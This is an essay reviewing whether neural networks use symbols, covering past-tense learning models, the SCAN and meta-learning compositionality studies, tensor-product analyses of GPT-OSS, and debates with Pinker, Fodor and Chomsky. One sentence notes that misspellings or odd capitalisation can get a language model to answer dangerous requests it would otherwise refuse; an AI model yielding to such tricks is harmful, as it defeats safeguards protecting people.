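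The model also got about a third of the new regular verbs wrong. For "mail" it produced "membled". Its childlike errors were less impressive than they looked, because Rumelhart and McClelland had first trained it on ten common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then suddenly added hundreds more, most of them regular. The model began adding "-ed" to irregular verbs just after the change. Pinker and Prince found no such jump in the speech that children hear.

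Pinker's own theory combines a rule with an associative memory that works much like a network. The rule adds "-ed" to any verb, unless the memory holds an irregular form, which blocks the rule. Fodor and Pylyshyn noted that classical theories don't require written rules. A classical machine can have its rules wired in, as a pocket calculator does, and needs to represent explicitly only the symbols that the rules operate on. So the fact that nobody wrote a rule into the past-tense model isn't in itself evidence against Pinker's theory.

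Later networks dealt with many of the complaints. In the early 1990s Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman trained a network with a hidden layer on a vocabulary that grew gradually, and it still made some childlike errors. Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach added information about meaning, which distinguishes "ring" from "wring". In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a modern network that reads and writes one sound at a time, so it handles the order of sounds easily. It got nearly all new regular verbs right.

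That settles whether a network can learn the past tense, but not whether it learns the way people do. Maria Corkery and colleagues (2019) trained the same kind of network repeatedly and compared its answers on made-up verbs with people's. The results varied between training runs, and even their average matched people's answers less well than an older rule-based model did. But the older model also gives Pinker's account little support. Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes, who built it, had found that people like a regular past tense better when the made-up verb resembles many existing regular verbs. A single rule that applies equally to every verb does not predict this, so they used many overlapping rules of differing reliability.

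### Pinker's list and the return of the language of thought

Pinker later widened the attack from verbs to thought in general, with the list in *The Blank Slate* of what a generic network would lack. Each of its five items poses its own problem:

- **Telling individuals from kinds.** If a pattern of features stands for a chair, two identical chairs produce the same pattern twice, and the network may not register that there are two.
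- **Building thoughts out of parts.** This is the problem that tensor products address.
- **Using "all" and "some".** "Every student read some book" could mean that they all read the same book or that each read a different one, and the words are the same either way.
- **Putting one thought inside another.** In "Bill thinks that John saw Mary" there are two agents, and the network has to keep them at separate levels.
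- **Reasoning with sharp categories.** A whale looks like a fish, and a system that goes by resemblance will tend to treat it as one.

The success of language models at such tasks is hard to reconcile with the list's confident tone. But Pinker was writing about generic networks, and a transformer has more structure. It keeps a separate pattern for every word in the text, and at each layer it multiplies the patterns together to determine which words should influence which. Pinker could say that engineers succeeded by adding some of the structure he had called for. Still, nobody had to program in the difference between "all" and "some", so he appears to have underestimated how much a fairly simple architecture could learn.

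The language of thought is the idea that people think in an inner code with words and grammar. Fodor used to call it "the only game in town". In 2023 Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum defended it in an article called "The Best Game in Town". Changing "only" to "best" is a concession, because they accept that the mind may also use images, associations and something like deep networks. They identify six features of a language of thought: separate constituents, roles that are independent of what fills them, predicates that apply to arguments, logical operators, abstract content, and the ability to use a thought in many kinds of inference. They argue that these features occur together in visual perception, in adults' quick intuitive judgments, and in infants and animals that have no language.

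Some of their evidence comes from an experiment with four cups. The experimenter hides one reward in cup A or B and another in cup C or D, then shows that A is empty. The best choice is B, which must contain a reward, while C and D each have a 50% chance. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey found in 2016 that three-year-olds tend to choose B, and Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues reported in 2021 that baboons do too. One explanation is that they reason "A or B; not A; therefore B". But an animal that tracked how likely each cup was to hold a reward would also choose B, without any inner symbol for "or" or "not".

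Thomas Griffiths and two colleagues objected to another part of the case, the success of psychological models that describe learners as searching through logical formulas. They argued that such models work at Marr's computational level, showing which conclusions people favour, and that a network without formulas in it could favour the same ones. McGrath and Russin point out that Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors still use the old charge that networks merely implement classical systems.

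In their own reply, McGrath, Russin and two colleagues asked whether the six features define a language of thought or are only signs of one. If the features define it, a network with all six would have a language of thought, however messy its internal workings. If they are only signs, something else must explain why they occur together, and that might be a network.

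## Do trained networks combine what they know systematically?

In Gareth Evans's test, a speaker learns one new word and then has to use it with familiar ones. The test is easy to run on a neural network, and Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni ran a version of it in *Generalization without systematicity* (2018), using a small artificial language called SCAN.

### Learning to jump

SCAN has about 20,000 commands, and a network has to translate each one into a list of actions. "Walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "walk left" becomes LTURN WALK, a left turn followed by a step. Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were the usual design for translation before the transformer. The networks learned from some of the commands and then had to translate others. How well they did depended on how the researchers divided the commands:

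| Commands in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random selection | Over 99% |
| Those that need longer lists of actions than any in training | About 21% |
| "Turn left" combined with other words, after training on "turn left" alone | About 90% |
| "Jump" combined with other words, after training on "jump" alone | About 1% |

When test commands are chosen at random, nearly all of them closely resemble commands in the training set, so a network can succeed by recombining pieces it has seen. In the "jump" test, the training set contains "jump" only on its own. The networks learned that "jump" means JUMP and that "walk twice" means WALK WALK, but they couldn't translate "jump twice". "Turn left" was easier because LTURN also occurs in the translations of "walk left", "run left" and many other commands, so the networks had practised combining it with other actions.

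Lake and Baroni suggested this weakness might partly explain why networks need so much training data. Someone who can reuse "twice" doesn't have to learn it again for every verb. Newer designs alone did not solve the problem. Even Griffiths and colleagues, who are generally optimistic about networks, acknowledge that perfectly systematic training data do not make a network generalise systematically.

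### Practice at combining

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni used an ordinary transformer but changed the training. Normally a network learns one language from many examples. They trained theirs on 100,000 exercises, each with a new miniature language, a few examples and some questions. Memorising the words was useless because their meanings kept changing, so the network had to get better at working out meanings from examples and combining them. Training a network on many small learning problems so that it learns how to learn is called meta-learning, and Lake and Baroni named their version "meta-learning for compositionality".

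The languages have invented words, and their meanings are rows of coloured discs. A learner might see these examples:

| Instruction | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| lug | blue |
| wif | green |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red, red, red |
| wif blicket lug | green, blue, green |
| dax kiki lug | blue, red |

The first four words each name a colour. "Fep" turns the disc before it into three, "blicket" puts the first disc on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after. "Zup" appears only on its own, as "jump" did. If the question is "zup fep kiki lug", "zup fep" gives three yellow discs and "kiki" puts the blue disc for "lug" in front of them, so the answer is blue, yellow, yellow, yellow.

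Lake and Baroni gave 25 people online 14 examples and 10 questions of this kind. The network received the same examples and a question as a single input, and answered without any change to its weights.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers where the row is longer than in any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that give one disc per word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
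| Share of errors with "kiki" that keep the discs in the order of the words | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The network's scores come from answers drawn at random, each with the probability the network gave it. When the network always gave its most probable answer instead, the best of ten training runs got every question right.

The researchers built in some of the network's resemblance to people, which makes it less impressive. During training, they replaced some of the correct answers with typical human mistakes, at about the rate at which people made them. They also compared the network with a symbolic program that knew the rules and made similar mistakes, and the two predicted people's answers about equally well. The network predicted better in a second experiment, in which 29 people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without seeing any examples. But it had trained on other participants' guesses,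 and the symbolic program had no way to learn from them.

The result about training is stronger, because a related method brought the error rate on SCAN's "jump" test below 1% in a network with no special machinery for symbols. So the 2018 failure was not due to a limit on what networks can represent. But the new network got every item wrong in the test with longer lists of actions.

### Changing the questions and the rules

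Two groups have since tested the published network again. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), Woydt, Wüst and colleagues found that its test exercises were less novel than they seemed. If we ignore which invented word stands for which colour or rule, 179 of the 200 exercises used a set of rules that had already occurred in training. The network could therefore have learned common sets of rules and then used the examples to match words to them.

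Woydt and colleagues also ran each test question ten times, and accuracy on the three worst of the 200 exercises was only 41%, 52% and 54%. In the worst, one word meant "repeat twice" and another meant "repeat three times". The only example with the first word also contained the second, and the network tended to treat both as "three times". These three exercises aren't typical, and the researchers also appear to have used the version trained on human mistakes, so it may have been trained to make some of these errors.

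Goodale and Mascarenhas avoided that problem by testing the version trained only on correct answers. They first kept the rules and examples the same and changed only the question. They generated 100 random questions and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours and rules. The network answered 51 of the questions correctly under every assignment, 25 under none, and 24 under only some.

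One question the network often got wrong has the form "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". "Dax blicket zup" gives red, yellow, red; "zup fep" gives three yellows; and "kiki" puts the three yellows first. The network got this right for 46% of the assignments, but it could answer "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", which differs by one word. Goodale and Mascarenhas compare the network to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne".

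They asked Lake about the failure, and he suggested shuffling the examples in case their order was the cause. Shuffling raised accuracy to 64%, so the network is sensitive to an order that shouldn't matter. Some of the errors are excusable because a learner could apply "kiki" before "blicket", which the hidden rules don't allow but the examples don't clearly forbid. If we accept that reading too, the network got 70% right with the original order and 86% with shuffled examples, and the remaining answers don't fit any reading.

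The network's accuracy also depended on the colour. It answered this question correctly 16% of the time when the word that appeared only on its own meant yellow, and 62% when it meant green. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 41% and 73%. A learner who had grasped the rules would do equally well with any colour.

Next, Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced the "three" in the rule "repeat three times" with other numbers. In training, every rule had produced between two and eight discs. Accuracy fell as the number rose from two towards eight, in line with how rarely such rules had appeared in training. Outside that range, the network could not learn the rule at all. It couldn't repeat a disc nine times, perhaps because of limited memory, but it also couldn't learn a rule that leaves a single disc unchanged. It failed even when the question was one of the examples and it only had to copy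 the answer.

They also trained new networks on different mixtures of rules. A network trained on shorter and longer rules, but none of length four, could not reliably learn to repeat something four times. A network trained on every length from two to eight in equal proportion had difficulty generalising at all.

Goodale and Mascarenhas conclude that Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge is still unmet. In their view, the network does not behave systematically, and even if it did, nobody has explained why such networks would have to. They admit that no one has tried their new questions on people, who got about a fifth of the original ones wrong, but they "strongly suspect" that people would do better than the network. They are almost certainly right about the changed rules, since anyone who can repeat a disc three times and five times can surely repeat it four times.

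This is convincing evidence against the network as a model of how people generalise, but much weaker evidence for their broader claim that present networks with generic architectures do not behave systematically. The network they tested had trained only on eight invented words and six colours. They point out that GPT-4, with far broader training, scored only 58% on the original task, but that result dates from 2023 and newer models may do much better.

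Lake and Baroni do not seem to have published a reply, but they partly anticipated the criticism in their 2023 paper, where they acknowledged that meta-learning alone would not let a standard network handle exercises unlike those it had practised on. The failures with one and nine discs are therefore less surprising than the failures on rules the network knew. Goodale and Mascarenhas trace the problem to the network's fixed weights, which also prevent it from learning words outside its original vocabulary. In other kinds of meta-learning, training produces good starting weights, and the network continues to adjust them on each new task. In 2025 Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used this approach to prepare a network on simple formal languages, and it could then learn from ordinary English text.

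### What larger networks can do

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Lake and four co-writers argue more broadly that people and networks now both display three abilities that once seemed to require symbols in the head.

The first is compositionality, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Language models can write a proof that there are infinitely many primes as a poem in the style of Shakespeare, and image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square. The training data probably contained few examples of either. Griffiths and colleagues call some of this evidence anecdotal and also list failures. Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. Misspellings or odd capital letters can get a language model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse, so its refusals look more like a collection of separate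 habits than a rule.

The second is productivity, the open-ended ability to handle new sentences. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a 2019 language model, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. Most of its new sentences were grammatical, even when they were false, so the novelty did not come mainly from grammatical mistakes. Networks often fail on sequences longer than those they trained on, as they did with SCAN. Griffiths and colleagues reply that limited memory may explain some of these failures, just as Fodor and Pylyshyn used it to explain people's trouble with nested clauses.

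The third ability is rapid learning, which depends on what a learner assumes before seeing any examples. Suppose "1, 2 → 3" is a valid string, and we have to guess another. Someone thinking of the number line might guess "3, 4 → 5", while someone looking for similar characters might guess "3, 4 → 3". The example fits both guesses, so only prior assumptions can favour one. Networks without earlier training have weak and unhelpful assumptions, and for a long time only symbolic models could reproduce the assumptions that people make. Meta-learning can now give a network such assumptions.

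Language models may get similar practice from ordinary text. Russin and colleagues review evidence that learning to predict words can work as a kind of meta-learning, which could explain how a language model can learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a small network that learned to infer rules from examples by practising on many tasks. It could then apply the rules to combinations of colours and animals that the examples had left out. Like people, it did better when related examples came in blocks than when they were mixed together, which gives some support to the comparison between networks and people.

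Griffiths and colleagues still want symbolic theories at Marr's computational level, because every network they discuss learned from data produced by symbolic systems, such as natural language, computer code, mathematics or artificial grammars. They think this training is essential to the results. But they reject the inference from systematic behaviour to symbols in the head. Networks without built-in symbols can behave in much the same way as people, so anyone who thinks that people manipulate symbols internally now needs better evidence.

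This conclusion is more modest than the list of abilities might suggest, and it is compatible with most of what Goodale and Mascarenhas found. Classicists can also object to the reliance on symbolic data. People invented the languages and wrote the code, so the networks' systematic behaviour may come from minds that were already systematic. Griffiths and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Children also encounter symbolic systems, especially at school, but in far smaller quantities and very different forms than language models do, and networks trained on what a child sees and hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

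### Looking inside

If a machine's behaviour doesn't reveal whether it uses symbols, researchers can look for them inside it. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the components of a transformer that determine which earlier words influence the current one. Some heads specialise in copying, and others work together in groups called circuits. To continue the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", some heads in a language model detect that "John" has occurred twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the one that remains. This circuit looks like a small program, but according to Griffiths and colleagues, minor changes in the syntax are enough to break it.

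In 2025 Yukang Yang, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported a more abstract mechanism. They gave language models sequences of words that followed a pattern, such as ABA, in which the third word repeats the first. Heads in the early layers recoded each word by its place in the pattern, so that different words received similar codes. Heads in the middle layers used those codes to continue the pattern, and later heads looked up the actual word. When the researchers copied the activity of these heads from one prompt to another, or switched the heads off, the answers changed as this account predicts. A placeholder that can stand for any word is very close to what classicists mean by a variable.

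Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière studied how such a mechanism develops. They trained a transformer on short programs in which one variable might take its value from a second, which took its value from a third. At first the network guessed, and then it learned shortcuts, such as favoring values that appeared early in the program. Eventually it learned to follow the chain of variables, but it kept some of the shortcuts.

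The most extensive study, *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), examines whether ordinary networks develop tensor products through training. Tensor products are Smolensky's method of multiplying the pattern for a word by the pattern for its role, which he intended for designing networks. Smolensky is one of the study's four researchers, so he has a stake in the answer.

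The researchers began with small networks that learned to copy, reverse or rearrange a list of letters. The first half of each network turned the list into a pattern of numbers, and the second half turned that pattern into an answer. They fitted a formula that used tensor products to build similar patterns from each letter and its position, then gave the second half these patterns instead of the first half's. Average accuracy was at least 97% for each of the 12 combinations of network design and task. A formula that recorded which letters were present, but not where, did badly.

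They then studied language models, focusing on GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in 2025 with public weights. The model did arithmetic, solved logic puzzles, predicted the output of short programs and changed the grammar of sentences. For each problem, the researchers took the model's patterns for the varying parts of the input and replaced them in all 25 layers with patterns from their formula. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points.

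A good imitation doesn't prove that the model uses the structure, so the researchers also edited the model's own patterns. To move "polite" in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they calculated

new pattern = old pattern − (polite ⊗ object's adjective) + (polite ⊗ subject's adjective)

with both tensor products converted to the scale of the model's own numbers. The model then continued as if the sentence had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". In another edit they changed the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8, and the answer went from −14 to −34. Across 31 kinds of edit, the intended change occurred about 90% of the time. When they edited only the pattern belonging to the word itself, replacing a word still worked nearly as well, but moving one often failed. The information about structure is therefore spread over the patterns for several words.

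McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the model might have a separate label for each combination, such as "scientist as subject", unrelated to "scientist as object". This is the defect that Fodor and Pylyshyn saw in codes like "John-agent". McCoy's team fitted the formula again, leaving out certain words in certain roles. If the labels were unrelated, the formula would have no basis for predicting the missing ones. It predicted them much better than chance in every task except arithmetic.

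These results are puzzling given the failures described earlier. A network that builds its patterns from reusable parts should handle new combinations, but networks trained on "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often go wrong when it is the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may produce orderly patterns only for combinations in the training data. They compare this to older systems that store a separate list of numbers for each word. In a well-known example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". But if "queen" had been missing from the training data, the system would not have learned the right numbers for it. If McCoy and colleagues are right, trained networks can have the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but they don't have it by default.

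### Implementation or approximation?

These findings count against the eliminative view, at least for language models on tasks like these. If symbols were only a loose way of describing a network from outside, we would not expect to be able to remove one from a model's internal pattern, put it back in another role and get the right change in the answer. The edits also answer Fodor and McLaughlin's objection to tensor products, since the constituents in GPT-OSS have no units of their own and still affect what the model does. The findings do not refute Ramsey, Stich and Garon, because their argument was about beliefs stored in the weights, while these experiments concern the sentence or sum the model is working on.

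It is less clear whether the findings favour the implementational view. McCoy and colleagues reject that view in favour of Smolensky's 1988 position that networks only approximate symbol systems, partly because the edits worked only about 90% of the time. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the roles themselves, and an edit can fail if those roles are slightly wrong.

Their other reason is better. They trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from the pattern a language model produces at the full stop. For complex sentences, it was right 71% of the time with the original patterns from GPT-OSS and 96% with the formula's imitations. They had never trained it on the imitations, so the imitations seem to be a cleaner version of a structure the model contains only roughly. An implementationalist could still call the difference noise, which every physical computer has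 to tolerate.

The evidence is also too narrow to support a claim about symbol systems in general. A short conventional program could do any of the tasks perfectly, so symbols were most likely to turn up in tasks like these. A classical system needs rules as well as symbols, and the formula describes how the model stores structure but not how the model uses it. The studies by Yang and Wu come closer to finding rules, but the shortcuts that remained in Wu's network fit the approximating view better than they fit a clean implementation.

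The pattern of errors could decide the matter. A network that relies on tensor products should confuse similar roles more often than dissimilar ones, while random noise should affect all roles about equally. McCoy and colleagues leave the study of these errors to future work.

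## Does the success of neural networks show how people think?

McCoy and colleagues looked inside a language model for symbols. Many people draw conclusions about the mind from neural networks without this step. They reason that since networks can now do something that people do, and nobody programmed symbols or rules into them, people probably manage without symbols and rules too.

Geoffrey Hinton is the best-known source of this inference. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. A line attributed to his award speech calls the success of machine translation the last nail in the coffin of symbolic AI. In a transcript of the speech, *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, he contrasts a "logic inspired" approach, which uses symbolic expressions and rules, with a "biologically inspired" one, which learns connection strengths.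 Networks that learned from translated sentences outperformed symbolic systems at translation, even though the task seemed well suited to the symbolic approach. Slides from the University of Toronto, where Hinton taught, call it "a perfect problem for symbolic AI", because sentences go in and come out as strings of symbols and linguists already know many of the rules.

The line was fair as a remark about building translation software, but the three prizewinners also drew a conclusion about people. In a 2015 *Nature* article, they wrote that neural translation raised serious doubts about whether understanding a sentence requires anything like internal symbolic expressions and rules of inference.

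### The argument from Python

In 2022 the Future Fund, a charitable foundation, offered prizes for essays that would change its mind about when AGI would arrive. It had put the chance at 20% by 2043. One entrant wrote three essays for online forums, arguing that the chance was close to zero. The third, *My argument against AGI*, points out that people had made such forecasts before. In about 1960 the US Air Force expected machines that could do serious military thinking by 1980. Rapid progress had been a bad reason to expect them then, so forecasters needed a better one now. The essayist thought that the new reason was a belief that networks resemble human cognition more closely than symbol systems do, and attacked the belief with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

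1. Suppose that when a network without classical symbols succeeds at a task, this shows that the task does not depend on a classical symbol system.
2. Networks without classical symbols write correct code in Python, a programming language.
3. Python would then not be a classical symbol system.
4. But it is one, so the supposition is false.

We know that Python is symbolic because people designed it that way. Its published grammar states, for example, that a conditional statement starts with "if", followed by an expression, a colon and some code. Other rules define what counts as an expression. Nobody has published a complete grammar of English, so we can't check in the same way whether a network's success at English is misleading.

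The argument confuses a language with the machinery that processes it. Most connectionists would agree that a grammar can describe English, but they doubt that speakers apply one in their heads. A programmer may not apply Python's published grammar either. The argument works better with Python's interpreter, the program that runs Python code, because it does break code into parts and apply rules to them. If a network learned to predict what Python programs print, nobody would conclude that the interpreter had no rules. So the essayist is right that a network's success at a task doesn't show how another system does it.

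The second essay, *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, adds a dilemma. If a network has internal operations that match Python's rules, it implements those rules and we learn nothing new from it. If it has no such operations, we can't learn anything about Python from its success. LeCun called the argument "ridiculous" on Twitter. The essayist took this to mean that he had no answer, but a one-word dismissal doesn't show whether he had one.

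### Why the forecast does not follow

One reader replied that human brains are also "just a bunch of neurons and some wet stuff". If neurons can produce symbolic thought, why couldn't an artificial network? The essayist agreed that brains manipulate symbols and that artificial networks can represent symbolic computations, but doubted that deep learning would ever train them to do it. Asked which difference between brains and networks was responsible, the essayist mentioned backpropagation, which the brain supposedly lacks. This difference in how the two learn doesn't show that only brains can learn to use symbols. Research on cortical circuits has also made it less certain that the brain lacks anything similar. The essayist admitted having no biological account of how neurons represent variables.

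Another reader objected that a machine doesn't have to think like a person to match one. The essayist accepted this for chess, where programs search far more positions than any player could, but not for general abilities such as finding the best explanation of what one sees. Someone who finds a picture of Winston Churchill in the sand concludes that a person drew it, not that an ant happened to leave that trail. Following Fodor, the essayist claimed that we cannot even ask how people do this in connectionist terms, and conceded that we cannot answer the question in symbolic terms. If neither kind of theory explains the ability, we can hardly use either to decide which kind of machine could have it.

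The Python argument supports only one of the essays' two conclusions, that a machine's success doesn't show how people think. The other conclusion, that there will be no AGI by 2043, is a forecast about what machines will do, and the argument, if anything, counts against it. The essayist holds that a network can do what a symbol system does without being one. If so, a network might match human thought even if human thought is entirely symbolic.

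To defend the forecast, the essayist claimed that this imitation works only where there are plenty of examples, as with English and Python, and breaks down in planning and creative work. That may be true of some abilities, but it needs separate evidence, and the evidence in the essays has not held up well. The essayist gave GPT-3, a 2020 language model, a sentence of the form "if A and B, then A", where A was that the moon is made of green cheese and B was that cows chew cud. Any such sentence is true, but GPT-3 answered that it was false. When a reader asked it to explain its answer step by step, it got the right answer a little less than half the time. The essayist also had not found a model that could reliably tell what "it" refers to in "The dog chased the cat but it got away". The same reader tried this sentence and a similar one on GPT-3, five times each, and reported that all ten answers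 were correct. LeCun had conceded that the models of 2022 could not write long, complex programs, which later models do routinely.

Even if neural networks' resemblance to brains is a bad reason to expect AGI, there may be better reasons. If nobody had a good reason to expect AGI, uncertainty would still be more sensible than assigning it a probability of zero.

### Matching people and working like them

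Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin found a similar mistake in brain research. In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* (2023), they reconstruct a common argument: if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what people do; this model correlates; so it does what people do. They doubt that anyone would defend the first step if it were spelled out. The sensible version is the reverse, that if a model does what people do, it will correlate with their data. Concluding from this that a model which correlates does what people do is affirming the consequent, the same mistake as concluding from a wet street that it has rained.

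Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and keep the same time. One contains cogs and the other a microchip, so taking one apart won't tell us how the other works.

Critics also accuse researchers of treating good matches between networks and people as proof that networks see as people do, without treating failures as proof against it. For example, an experimenter can make a network label a panda as a gibbon by changing the pixels of a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice. Researchers usually conclude from such failures only that the network needs different training.

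Science would be impossible if evidence had to amount to proof, and Guest and Martin say that they do not want to force inductive reasoning into a deductive form. A match can make a shared mechanism more likely. How much more depends on how surprising the match would be otherwise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a match if the mechanism is shared ÷ chance of a match if it is not)

Suppose the odds that a network works like the brain start at 1 to 4, and that we would see a certain match between the two 90% of the time if it does and 30% if it doesn't. Seeing the match triples the odds, to 3 to 4. But if developers trained the network to produce that match, we should expect it whatever the mechanism, and the odds hardly change. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so writing like people is weak evidence that they think like people. Centaur learned from people's choices, so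 choosing like people is weak evidence in its case too.

Resemblances between networks and people are better evidence when nobody trained for them, especially when they are shared mistakes. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) report in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that about 5 to 10% of children's productions in studies of English, German and Spanish wrongly apply a regular pattern, as in "feeled". Children wrongly apply an irregular pattern, as in "wang" for "winged", far less often, at a rate of 0.2% in English. The paper cites several studies in which modern networks failed to reproduce this imbalance despite high accuracy. This is evidence against those networks as models of children, though Kodner and colleagues accept that a future design might do better.

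### Can psychologists ignore the machinery?

The clocks are an example of multiple realisability, the idea that different physical systems can do the same job. The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied it to the mind in the 1960s. If pain or belief is defined by what it does, creatures without neurons and even computers might have it too. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build AGI, but it is also why a machine's success reveals so little about how people think.

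Some philosophers have further concluded that psychologists can ignore brains and networks altogether, as a programmer can ignore the wiring of a laptop. McGrath and Russin think this confuses two kinds of independence, one about what beliefs are and the other about how to study them. If beliefs can exist in many physical forms, we can't identify belief with one type of brain state, but studying one of those forms could still be a good way to learn about beliefs.

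In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that the mind cannot be multiply realised, because neuroscience has plainly helped psychology. According to McGrath and Russin, this argument shares Fodor's mistaken assumption that multiple realisation would make the brain irrelevant, though it reaches the opposite conclusion. They accept both that the brain is relevant and that minds may take many forms.

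Their point about chess, that the pieces can help someone who is still working out the rules, also answers half of the essayist's dilemma. We know the whole grammar of Python, but not of English. If a network implemented a grammar, we could ask which operations it used and whether it had needed any of them at the start. McGrath and Russin say the findings might lead linguists to revise their theories without abandoning syntax.

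Those answers would still be about the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends using mechanisms found in models as a source of testable hypotheses, not as a substitute for evidence from the relevant field. For instance, the tensor products in GPT-OSS give psychologists a reason to check whether people confuse similar roles in a sentence, but they are not evidence that people do.

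### Do language models refute Chomsky?

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1950s that children could not learn grammar from what they hear unless they were born with constraints on what a grammar can be, which he called universal grammar. For example, to turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is", not the first, to the front. The rule depends on the structure of the sentence, not on word order. In Chomsky's view, children do not consider the simpler rule "move the first 'is'", although many of the sentences they hear would fit it.

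In his 2023 paper "Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language", the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models learn grammar even though their design is "relatively unconstrained". He also argued that they count as theories of language, and that methods for training them on small amounts of text would inevitably improve.

Kodner and colleagues replied that a child hears at most about ten million words a year and produces largely grammatical sentences by about the age of three. They also questioned whether the models are unconstrained. Mathematical results on learning show that no method can learn every computable language from every kind of data in a feasible time. A learner that succeeds with little data must therefore favour some possibilities over others. Kodner and colleagues suggested that if engineers build such preferences into a small model, the preferences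 are "some form of the Universal Grammar".

That last step uses the term too broadly. The mathematics shows that a learner needs some preferences, but not that they have to be about grammar. Transformers also learn to process images and computer code, so whatever preferences they start with are unlikely to be specific to language. If a child could learn grammar with equally general preferences, it would be odd to count that as evidence for Chomsky's view.

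Piantadosi's title claims too much as well. A model trained on trillions of words disproves the claim that no general learner could pick up grammar from text, but not the claim that a child needs innate help to learn it from a child's experience. The small models in the BabyLM Challenge are more relevant, but Kodner and colleagues found a weakness in BLiMP, a set of test sentences used in the challenge. In two-thirds of its items on subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun. A model could therefore score 100% on the agreement items by matching the verb to the first noun, without using the sentence's structure.

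They also deny that a language model is a theory at all. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well using combinations of circles, but it was wrong about how they move. A theory has to explain, and researchers can't yet explain most of what happens inside a language model. This is a fair objection to treating a finished model as a theory of English, but a weaker one to claims about learning, because a training run can test the clear hypothesis that a general learner can acquire a particular rule from a particular text.

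### Impossible languages

In 2023 Chomsky and two colleagues claimed in the *New York Times* that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally easily. An impossible language has rules that no human language uses and that children supposedly could not acquire naturally, such as rules that depend on counting words. If the claim is true, the models cannot explain why human languages have the forms they do.

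Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim in 2024. They altered the BabyLM text to make impossible versions of English. In some they shuffled or reversed the words. In another they replaced the ending of a verb like "walks" with a marker placed four words later, which gave sentences such as "She walk to the old shop S daily". They trained small GPT-2-style networks from scratch on each version and measured how well the networks predicted the text during training.

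The networks learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions. Random shuffling is a poor test because it destroys information, which makes the text harder for any learner. The fixed rearrangements are a fairer test because a learner who worked out the scheme could undo it. The networks did worse on those too. The disadvantage was small with the displaced marker, and the networks still largely learned the rule.

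Later results are mixed. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests in 12 languages. GPT-2 usually found a real language easier than its impossible versions, but the real languages as a group did not separate cleanly from the impossible ones. Also in 2025, Imry Ziv and colleagues tested more languages and more kinds of alteration, and found that in most cases GPT-2 learned the real and altered versions equally easily. The linguist Tim Hunter made a more basic objection to the marker test. Chomsky's argument is about rules that depend on how words group into phrases, but neither of the rules Kallini and colleagues compared, counting four words and putting the marker next to the verb, depends on that grouping.

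These networks learn some languages more easily than others, but the differences in difficulty do not closely follow the line between possible and impossible languages. They may come from something quite general, such as the networks connecting words more easily when they are close together.

### The new associationism

The comparisons with Python, clocks and grammar all concern specific machinery. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) looks for a more general lesson. He leaves experiments to determine whether AI is a good model of human learning, and asks what we should conclude if it is. His answer concerns the form learning takes rather than units and weights.

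That form is supervised learning, the gradual correction of errors that trained the face-sorting network. Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", has said that it doesn't happen in nature and that "Squirrels don't go to school." Rothschild replies that much of the progress in AI came from finding ways to do without a teacher who supplies the right answers. For a language model, the right answer is the next word of the text. Image generators learn by adding noise to a picture and predicting what they added. A chess program can use its estimate of a position a little later in the game as the target for its current estimate, so it can correct that estimate before the game ends.

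Rothschild connects this to associationism, the old view that people and animals learn by gradually strengthening and weakening associations. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for conditioning experiments, such as Pavlov's with dogs. In simplified form it is:

change in association = learning rate × (actual outcome − predicted outcome)

If food counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.2, a dog that hears a bell before each meal has a bell-food association of 0.2 after the first meal, 0.36 after the second and 0.488 after the third. The dog's prediction is the sum of the associations for every signal present, so once the bell fully predicts the food, the dog learns nothing about a light that comes on with the bell. Rescorla noted that this rule is virtually the same as one for training simple networks.

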